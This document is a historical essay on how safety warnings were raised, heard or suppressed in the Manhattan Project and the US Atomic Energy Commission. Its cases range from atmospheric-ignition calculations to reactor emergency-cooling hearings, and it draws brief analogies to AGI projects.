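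The thin margin of 1.6 is for air at 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around a bomb at about one million degrees, partly because a bomb has to heat its own casing and machinery first. The hot region would also have to be large, since the helium nuclei travel about 57 metres before they give up their energy. Heating only the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the energy of about 18,000 megatons of TNT, roughly 900,000 times the yield of the first bomb. Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, so the bomb would need to be nearer a hundred million times as powerful as the first. Even if such an impossibly large bomb existed, electrons in a big enough fireball would lose extra energy to the light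 passing through it, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test in July 1945, so it can't have reassured anyone at the time. Bethe remembered that Konopinski and a colleague had done detailed work on the question at Los Alamos, and there are references to a 1943 report that has not been found. David Hawkins, the laboratory's official historian, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had ruled ignition out. So there was a wartime calculation, probably similar to the one in LA-602, but nobody can now check how complete it was.

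In *Elites and AI*, Jonah Sinick says the project analysed and dismissed the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere without much double-checking. That seems a little harsh, since Bethe and Konopinski worked on it separately and both made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. But everyone who checked the argument belonged to the project. In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a later hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. The 1946 report ends by allowing for "some other less simple mode of burning" and recommending further work.

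In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that they fuse less readily than Teller's group had assumed. They add that Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, did not know at the time why anyone wanted them.

### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts say that the project's leaders accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in 1959. She reported an interview in which Compton said that he would have stopped the test if the risk were above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Horgan, however, gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.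 Ball doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

No known calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 compares energies and contains no probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, makes this point but also notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and infers that Compton probably did say it. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". In 1976 Bethe had written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. Soon after the war he had been more guarded in public, telling a Senate committee, as Time reported, that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

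Both men could be right, since Bethe was describing what the physics allowed and Compton may have been describing how much risk he would tolerate. Even as a tolerance, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is startling. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so it means about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. There was also no agreed procedure for setting the tolerance. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, the most senior person known to have worried about the danger was relying on other people's assurances.

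There is no sign that anyone put the question to Roosevelt or his successor, Harry Truman. The German leadership did hear a version of it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stop and got no clear answer. Speer discussed the fear with Hitler, who joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

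Conant was at the test site on 16 July 1945. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He had heard the theorists' assurances, and minutes earlier people had been joking about ignition while Fermi offered bets on it. Bethe said he never thought about ignition that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a small part he had helped design, would fail.

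The last known doubter of the wartime era was Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate from outside the project who worked on high pressures. In early 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the navy's plan to explode a bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. Los Alamos forwarded the letter to Groves. There is no evidence that it changed the tests, although it may have prompted the three physicists to write LA-602.

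### Radiation

Radiation was already known to be dangerous. Women who painted watch dials with radium had died of bone cancer and other diseases in the 1920s and 1930s, and physicists knew colleagues who had been injured by X-rays, so the project had health staff almost from the start. Robert Stone, a radiologist, set up a health division in Compton's laboratory in 1942. Louis Hempelmann led a health group at Los Alamos from 1943, and Stafford Warren, a professor of radiology, became the army's chief medical officer for the whole project. They adopted the existing American limit for X-ray workers, a tenth of a roentgen (a unit of radiation exposure) per day.

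Plutonium was new, so there was no limit on how much a worker's body should hold. The doctors first set one at five micrograms, by comparison with radium. In July 1945 the chemist Wright Langham got it cut to one microgram. To learn how the body excretes plutonium, doctors working for the project and its successor injected it into 18 hospital patients between April 1945 and July 1947, without their informed consent. The doctors were trying to protect workers, but they endangered patients who had no part in the work.

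The most effective source of caution may have been a contractor, the chemical company DuPont, which agreed in late 1942 to build and run the reactors that made plutonium for a fee of one dollar and a government promise to cover its losses. DuPont had long experience with explosives factories and insisted on keeping the reactors far from towns. The first plan put them in Tennessee, but DuPont and Groves thought that too close to Knoxville. They looked for a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles, and chose Hanford in Washington state.

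DuPont's engineers also gave the reactor 2,004 channels for fuel, though the physicists' design called for about 1,500. Some of the Chicago physicists resented this as needless delay. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it shut down within hours because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. The extra channels let the engineers add enough fuel to overcome this effect. DuPont had influence because Groves needed it and it could have refused the job. None of the health staff had that advantage, since they all worked for the people responsible for the schedule.

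Once Hanford was running, its operators put speed ahead of caution. Used fuel becomes less radioactive if it is left to cool before it is dissolved to extract the plutonium. To supply the first bombs sooner, the operators shortened the cooling time, and the plant released hundreds of thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it in 1945. Nobody warned the people downwind, who learned of the releases in 1986, when the government published the records.

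Secrecy also created a danger inside the factories. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the material was for. Feynman said Oppenheimer instructed him to tell the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff learned how the material behaved, and the officers agreed to let them be told. The episode supports the worry that a secret AGI project would keep warnings from the people who needed them, though it also suggests that a director with enough standing can get a rule changed quickly.

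Two physicists died in accidents at Los Alamos while bringing plutonium close to the point where a chain reaction starts. Harry Daghlian was working alone on the evening of 21 August 1945 when he dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly, and he died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, and the laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand. Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so the race can't explain them. The laboratory had kept using the method after Daghlian's death, and habits formed in the rush to build the bomb seem to have persisted after the reason for rushing was gone.

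The test in New Mexico, code-named Trinity, brought the clearest conflict between safety and the schedule. Until spring 1945 the planners had thought mainly about blast. Two theorists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, then warned that the cloud could drop dangerous radioactive dust far from the site. The doctors held conferences on medical hazards, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, draws on the record of them. They sent out monitors by car and stationed about 160 soldiers with vehicles to evacuate ranches and towns. According to one later account, when a doctor took the plan to Groves, the general asked whether he was some kind of propagandist for Hearst, the newspaper owner.

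The doctors set the upper limit for residents at 75 roentgens over two weeks. That was more than fifty times the 1.4 roentgens a worker could receive in the same period under the daily limit. Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, preferred a date later that week, but Groves wanted a result for Truman, who was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. Groves and Oppenheimer kept the date but delayed the test by an hour and a half because of rain, which would have brought the dust down faster.

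Residents got no warning before the explosion. Afterwards the nearby air base announced that an ammunition store had blown up and that it might be desirable to evacuate a few people because of gas shells. Nobody was evacuated. Monitors found some of the highest radiation readings in a canyon, and discovered a day later that a family lived close by. They mostly measured radiation outdoors and paid little attention to what people ate and drank, although many local families collected rainwater from their roofs. Within a week Warren told Groves that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over a strip almost 90 miles long, and that any future test of that size needed a site with nobody living within about 150 miles. His concern came from evidence and he reported it promptly, but only to Groves. Congress did not make the New Mexico families eligible for compensation until 2025.

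### What the bomb would do to the world

Several scientists were more worried about what would happen if the bomb worked. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from his occupied country in 1943 and joined the project as a consultant. He thought that other countries would soon learn to make bombs, and that a secret Anglo-American weapon would set off an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, while their countries were still allies, and to offer a system of shared control.

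Unlike most worried advisers, Bohr got to meet both Churchill and Roosevelt. His meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly, but Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when they met in August. In September the two leaders signed a note that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. The note also called for steps to ensure that Bohr was "responsible for no leakage of information, particularly to the Russians", and Churchill suggested privately that Bohr ought to be locked up.

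Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left. He is the only scientist known to have quit Los Alamos for that reason. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He also recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though his memory is the only source for that remark.

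James Franck, a German Nobel laureate in Compton's laboratory, had joined on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before the United States used a bomb, if no other country had one by then. In June 1945 he chaired a committee, with Szilard among its members, which argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start an arms race. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from other countries. Franck and Compton took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, so they left it with his staff. In an attached note, Compton wrote that the report had neglected the lives that a quick end to the war might save.

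The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up in May 1945 to advise on atomic policy, should have weighed these arguments. Bush and Conant were members, and Groves attended. On 1 June, ten days before the Franck Report was finished, the committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. It then asked four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, whether a demonstration could end the war. They replied that they could propose none likely to do so, and said they had no special competence in political or military questions. The committee kept to its recommendation. One member, the navy under secretary Ralph Bard, later changed his mind and argued for a warning.

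Seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version of Szilard's petition, dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms, and to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. They sent it through official channels, as the rules required, but Groves held it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Germany, and the president apparently never saw it. Reservations about how to use the bomb were common at the laboratory. In a poll of 150 scientists there, which Compton had ordered, only 15 per cent wanted to use it in the most militarily effective way. The largest group, 46 per cent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, though the wording left unclear whether that would spare a city. At the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May, Groves had complained of scientists of "doubtful discretion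 and uncertain loyalty", whom he wanted to remove when it was convenient.

The project's leaders examined dangers to the mission but set aside objections to its purpose. A bomb that ignited the atmosphere would have defeated everyone's aims, and a physicist could calculate the risk without delaying the work. Bohr, Franck and Szilard, by contrast, were asking officials to give up an advantage because of a political forecast. Similarly, staff took radiation seriously where it threatened workers or production, but much less seriously where warning the public would have revealed the project.

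Even so, the men in charge did think about the arms race. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that the American lead would be temporary and recommended international control, for much the same reasons as Bohr. Stimson raised the problem with Truman in April 1945. They could raise these concerns without losing their positions because they treated them as something to deal with after the bomb was built, and did not ask to change the schedule.

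This is partly encouraging for AGI, since losing control of an AI would also ruin the mission. But a few experts could work out the answer to Teller's question, and others could later check it by measurement. Nobody has an equivalent of the safety factor for a misaligned AI. If the evidence stayed ambiguous, a project's leaders might see a request to pause as more like Szilard's petition than Teller's question.

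### The race with Germany

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, argues that the scientists' central mistake was believing they were in a race. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, before Groves took command. The German physicists expected the work to take years, and the war economy had no materials or labour to spare. Belfield adds that Heisenberg could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, though Ball thinks this had little to do with the decision. Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Without it, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have had a better chance.

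The fear shaped what people did. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" but, according to Ball, worked on it during the war because he assumed the Germans would have had the same idea.

One reply is that the scientists were right to act on what they knew. Germans had discovered fission, Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster even if it was unlikely. Belfield agrees that taking part was arguably justified at the time, but advises finding out whether a rival is really racing before joining in. Groves set up an intelligence mission for that purpose only in late 1943, and it found no convincing evidence until November 1944, when its scientists read captured German papers in Strasbourg.

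Belfield's claim that the bomb would have come a decade later is harder to defend. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade Bush and Conant. Britain couldn't easily have built one during the war, but once the physics was public, several countries would probably have tried in peacetime. The weaker claim, that the bomb would have come somewhat later, is easier to accept.

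The most damaging reply to Belfield's essay came from a reader who pointed out that other scientists at Los Alamos had much the same information as Rotblat and stayed. Belief in a race explains why they started, but not why the work went on at full speed after Strasbourg, or after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the project had a new enemy in Japan, a rival in the Soviet Union, two enormous factories, and thousands of people who wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Belfield agreed that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting one. Better intelligence in 1942 might have changed Roosevelt's decision, but it arrived later, when Rotblat was the only physicist whose plans it changed.

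## The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1975

The Manhattan Project ended too early to show how worried scientists would fare inside a permanent programme. Its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, directed American nuclear work for 28 years. Congress created it in 1946, and the following January its five civilian commissioners took over the wartime laboratories and factories. The law also created a General Advisory Committee of nine experts to advise them. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Conant and Fermi were members, so people who had worked on the bomb project now had an official way to advise against what the programme did next.

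### Promoter and regulator

The commission began by making nuclear weapons. A 1954 law then allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations, and required the commission both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) finds that weapons and promoting nuclear power took most of the commission's money and attention. The few staff who wrote the safety rules wanted them strict enough to protect people but not so strict that they deterred investors.

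The commission was even freer in running its own reactors, because it had no independent safety authority over the work it did itself. Its weapons plants didn't need the licences that private companies did. It promised to run the plants safely but reserved the right to depart from its standards for reasons of national security, and its director of regulation could only advise on the plants.

Congress supervised the commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives and came to control the commission's whole budget. Its members mostly wanted the commission to move faster. In 1956 Congressman Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed making the commission build six power plants itself, because they thought private industry was too slow. The House narrowly rejected the bill. Holifield, a Californian who had run a menswear shop, sat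 on the committee from 1946 to 1974 and periodically chaired it. He wanted nuclear power to be both safe and widespread, but according to Walker he was less inclined to say which should come first when the two conflicted.

### The advisers oppose the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the five commissioners, urged the others to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or "super". This would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller had wanted to build one since 1942, but nobody yet had a workable design.

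The commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. They judged that an imaginative programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Deuterium was cheap, so once the bomb worked, its makers could enlarge it almost without limit. Theory could not settle whether a design would work, and the only way to find out was to build one and explode it.

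The eight did not oppose nuclear weapons. In the same report, they asked for studies of how to make more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. But they all opposed an all-out effort to build the super, and differed only over how firmly the United States should renounce it.

Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed the majority annex. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", because it could become a weapon of genocide and its dangers to humanity far outweighed any military advantage. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. They hoped the country could set an example of limits on war by refusing to build the super bomb.

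Fermi and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, signed the minority annex. They used stronger language, calling the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed only a conditional refusal. They wanted the president to say that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test.

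The commissioners split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman of 9 November 1949. The chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against it. Smyth argued that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a programme already running at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controlling such weapons, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

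In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, dated 25 November, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States had to be as well armed as any possible enemy, and that "a government of atheists" would not give up the bomb on moral grounds. He warned that the Soviets might have started years earlier and be close to finishing. Against his opponents, he quoted a scientific panel from June 1945 that included some of the 1949 advisers. It had called fusion one of the most important subjects to study and asked for the work to continue. Oppenheimer and Fermi had both sat on that panel, so their opposition in 1949 was at least partly a concern they acquired after years of helping to investigate the weapon.

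Another member of that panel, Ernest Lawrence, now sided with Strauss. Lawrence ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley and had a Nobel prize. He and Teller lobbied officials and members of Congress, arguing that the Soviets would build the bomb whatever the Americans did. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had "become missionaries for the project", and that members of the Joint Committee had returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic.

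Later evidence supports Lawrence and Teller's view of Soviet intentions. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had been working on it since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. But the majority annex didn't depend on Soviet goodwill, because its signatories thought the United States could safely let the Soviets build the bomb first, a claim nobody ever tested.

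Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his objections, and Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. The advisers had got much further than Szilard did in 1945, since they had persuaded three of the five commissioners and had their views put to the president, but Truman gave more weight to the Soviets' ability to build the bomb than to the advisers' arguments.

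Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman of the committee. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with a promising design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer found the idea "technically sweet", as he later put it, and stopped opposing the work. The first full-scale test, in November 1952, destroyed a Pacific island.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

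Strauss became chairman of the commission in July 1953. That November William Borden, formerly the chief staff member of the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets, and in December the commission suspended his security clearance. Almost all the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, or a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

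A three-member board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, had access to FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. Oppenheimer said the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent and unqualified. In the extract in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb asked whether the annex had said the bomb should never be produced, and whether it had rejected only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer replied. "It opposed the program."

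The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result four to one. Strauss and his colleagues relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and said they were not judging his advice on the bomb. Smyth, the only commissioner left from the three who had opposed the bomb in 1949, dissented.

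Historians disagree about how far Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb caused his downfall. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, in *American Prometheus*, and Priscilla McMillan, in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, argue that it was a political campaign in which Strauss and supporters of the bomb used an old file to remove an opponent. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, who study Soviet espionage, conclude that Oppenheimer was never a spy but had belonged to the Communist Party and lied about it. If they are right, security officials had reason to distrust him regardless of his views on the bomb.

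The timing supports Bird, Sherwin and McMillan. The commission had reviewed most of the same file in 1947 and cleared Oppenheimer, with Strauss's agreement. By 1953 his advice on weapons had made him powerful enemies, although Eisenhower had also tightened the rules on clearances. But opposing the hydrogen bomb can't have been enough to lose him his clearance, because Conant, Fermi and Rabi had opposed it just as strongly and kept theirs. His opponents wanted to remove him because of his advice, and his past gave them a way to do it. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

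Most of Oppenheimer's allies on the committee left without scandal. Five of the eight members who signed the 1949 annexes were still on the committee when *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) described its work. The attendance list of the General Advisory Committee (1954) for 27 May 1954, the day the board in Oppenheimer's security hearing reported, includes only two of them, Rabi and Oliver Buckley. Rabi was now chairman, but the newer members included John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, who had both supported the hydrogen bomb. Routine appointments changed the committee's outlook more than the hearing did, though other scientists probably learned more about the risks of dissent from the hearing.

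### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, six weeks before the hearing opened, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield equivalent to about 6 million tons (megatons) of TNT, but it yielded 15. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee record a test, almost certainly Bravo, that yielded 14 megatons against an expected range of 2 to 8.

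The designers had misjudged the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Only about 40 per cent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6, and the designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving a neutron free to cause more reactions. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel, increasing both the blast and the radioactive debris.

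When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they assumed that an unmeasured reaction would happen as easily as possible. Bravo's designers assumed that a poorly understood reaction would hardly happen, which endangered anyone living nearby.

Wind forecasts had become less favourable the night before Bravo, but the commanders went ahead. Radioactive ash fell on 82 people from Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles away, 28 American servicemen on Rongerik, and more than 150 people on Utirik. The Americans evacuated the servicemen the next day and the people of Rongelap about two days after the explosion. Many of the islanders had burns and lost hair. The navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before much smaller tests in 1946, but not before Bravo. The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator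 died that September. The boat had been outside the danger zone, but Strauss told reporters that it must have been inside.

In 1949 the advisers had warned that theory would be an unreliable guide to the weapon and that its radioactivity might have global effects. The commissioners took the second warning seriously enough to order studies. Strauss reported in his letter to Truman that it would take many hundreds of bombs to pollute the world's atmosphere, rather than the ten or so the commission had feared. That finding was reassuring about global contamination, but it didn't show what one bomb could do to people 100 miles away.

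After Bravo, the advisers recorded in their minutes that the test was successful and the fallout a very serious problem. The public argument that followed had more effect than their private discussions. According to Walker, scientific bodies sharply reduced the radiation doses they considered acceptable, partly because of public concern, and the commission adopted the lower limits. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

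### Alvin Weinberg and the safety of reactors

Teller, the most determined supporter of the hydrogen bomb, was also one of the first to press for safe reactors. In the late 1940s he led a committee that reviewed reactor hazards. According to the nuclear engineer Nick Touran, designers nicknamed it the "New Piles Prevention Committee", "pile" being an early word for a reactor. Teller wanted both to arm quickly and to prevent accidents, and nobody thought his caution about reactors would help the Soviets.

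Alvin Weinberg later became the best-known internal critic of reactor safety. He had helped to design reactors for the Manhattan Project, and from 1955 to 1973 he directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which the chemical company Union Carbide ran for the commission. He thought nuclear power could save the world from running out of food and energy. He had also suggested the pressurised-water reactor, a type cooled by ordinary water, which the navy used in submarines and power companies then adopted.

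In his 1994 memoir, excerpted in Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography* (2022), Weinberg admitted that he and his colleagues had rarely compared the built-in safety of different reactors and had assumed that engineers could make any design safe. According to Touran's notes on the memoir, a colleague worked out the worst consequences of an accident at an Oak Ridge reactor, but Weinberg refused to release the alarming results because the study did not explain how such an accident could happen. He later thought that people would condemn him for that today.

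He therefore seems to have acquired most of his concern over time. It grew as power companies ordered larger reactors. A concrete and steel shell, the containment, was meant to hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted, but engineers realised in the 1960s that the molten fuel of a big reactor might break through it. They could no longer claim that a catastrophe was impossible, only that it was unlikely. In 1972 Weinberg wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering almost unlimited energy in return for permanent vigilance.

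Weinberg's main opponent was Milton Shaw, who had worked under Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's reactor programme. Shaw ran the commission's reactor development and also controlled its safety research. He wanted to build a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, cooled by liquid sodium. Weinberg wanted to develop a different breeder, with its fuel dissolved in molten salt. By Weinberg's account, Shaw had little confidence in him because Oak Ridge was promoting the wrong breeder and, worse, "being troublesome over the question of reactor safety". Holifield finally told Weinberg that if he was worried about safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy".

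Union Carbide's managers told Alvin Weinberg in 1972 that they were firing him, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008). Roberto and Nestor (2014), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, date this to late that year and also describe growing conflict with the commission and Holifield over safety. He took leave and formally left in December 1973. Physics Today's *Alvin Martin Weinberg* goes further, stating that he lost his job because of his warnings about safety.

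Weinberg gave a milder and more complicated account in an interview for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995). He agreed that Shaw and Holifield had wanted him fired, but stressed the quarrel over breeders and Holifield's fury at a plan to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory. He also thought that 26 years as a director, by his own count, was long enough. Safety was surely part of the reason for his removal, since his memoir and the two academies' tributes agree on it, though the tributes may rely on his own account. Safety is also hard to separate from the dispute over breeders, because he said he preferred the molten-salt design for its safety.

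### The emergency-cooling hearings

An argument about broken cooling pipes in reactors brought these disagreements into public view. A large reactor of the time held about 100 tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal rods, and water flowing between them carried off the heat. If a pipe burst and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but the fuel's radioactivity would keep heating the rods. Unless an emergency system flooded the core again within about a minute, the rods would rupture, and without cooling the fuel would eventually melt.

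Designers had relied mainly on simplified computer calculations to show that the emergency system would work. In late 1970 engineers at the commission's test station in Idaho tried it on a small model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that the original water had escaped through. The computer programs had not predicted this, although the model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail. Experiments at Oak Ridge had also shown fuel rods swelling and bursting at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum that the commission was about to allow.

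By then power companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on reactors, and each month of delay cost them millions. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two of the commission's own specialists, warned that nobody could predict the emergency system's performance well enough to justify licences. Then, in June 1971, the commission adopted interim safety rules that every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet, and it stopped paying for the Oak Ridge experiments the same month.

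The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the issue. Its team included the physicist Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. They visited Oak Ridge and were surprised to find that the laboratory's specialists mostly agreed with them. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) describes the national hearings that opened in January 1972, after local challenges had forced the commission to defend its rules. The text is an online copy of a chapter from the early 1970s and is sympathetic to Ford.

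Ford and Myron Cherry, a lawyer for the environmental groups, questioned the commission's own experts. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that had drafted the rules, said he could not support them. A 20 per cent change in one number, which was within measurement uncertainty, might mean that an approved system failed to prevent a meltdown. The head of the task force disagreed, but admitted that Lauben understood the subject better than he did. An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, read out the names of 28 colleagues in the laboratories and at headquarters who he said shared his doubts.

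Witnesses also described how Shaw's office had kept such doubts quiet. Curtis Haire, who managed the safety programme in Idaho, testified that the office had made his laboratory cut discussion of what the failed tests might mean for real reactors. Shaw agreed that this was "censoring" in a sense, and said that official reports should be factual and not speculative. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, found that from 1965 to 1968 Shaw's office had diverted or failed to spend $12 million that Congress had provided for reactor safety.

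James Schlesinger, who became the commission's chairman in 1971, telephoned Weinberg and asked him to make sure that Oak Ridge's witnesses spoke freely. Weinberg passed this on to his staff. He wrote to Schlesinger that he distrusted elaborate calculations which nobody had checked with full-scale experiments, and that the commission should have consulted its laboratories before it wrote the rules. But Schlesinger's request did not protect everyone. The commission moved Rosen to an advisory post in the month the hearings opened, and Haire lost his position after he testified, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. At Oak Ridge, the only way Weinberg could protect people who had offended Shaw was to transfer them to work that Shaw did not control.

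The critics won much of what they wanted, though Ford and Kendall had hoped for more. In December 1973 the commission lowered the permitted peak temperature of the fuel rods' metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and made the required calculations stricter, and some operators had to run their reactors at lower power. The hearings had established that a partly tested safety system could not be assumed to work, but they had focused mainly on a burst pipe. The worst American accident at a commercial plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, began instead with a small leak that the operators misread, and about half the fuel melted.

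### Why the reactor critics did better

Critics of reactors could use public evidence. The commission had not classified its civilian reactor programme, outsiders had a right to challenge it at a licensing hearing, and the commission released internal memoranda under threat of a lawsuit. Sympathetic employees posted other documents to Cherry in unmarked envelopes. In 1949 the advisers had asked the government to declassify enough about the hydrogen bomb for the president to explain a decision against it. The government kept most of their report secret until 1974, so for 25 years few people outside the government could use their arguments.

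The reactor critics also asked for less. They wanted better experiments and stricter safety rules, which might force reactors to run at lower power. That would cost companies money but would not give the Soviet Union a weapon that the United States lacked. Some of the critics had also won a concession on radiation. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the commission's Livermore laboratory, had argued publicly since 1969 that the commission allowed reactors to release too much radiation, and in 1971 it proposed stricter limits.

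Turnover both hurt and helped the people who took safety seriously. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the next chairman, took safety research away from Shaw, who soon left. He and Weinberg lost their positions within about a year of each other. Ray did not need an earlier concern about emergency cooling to act, because the hearings had already made the evidence available to her.

Congress went further in 1974 with the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the commission from January 1975 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission that had no duty to promote nuclear power. Weinberg had argued for such a separation. The new body was an independent safety authority for private reactors, and could refuse a licence or shut down a power station without asking the people responsible for building more of them.

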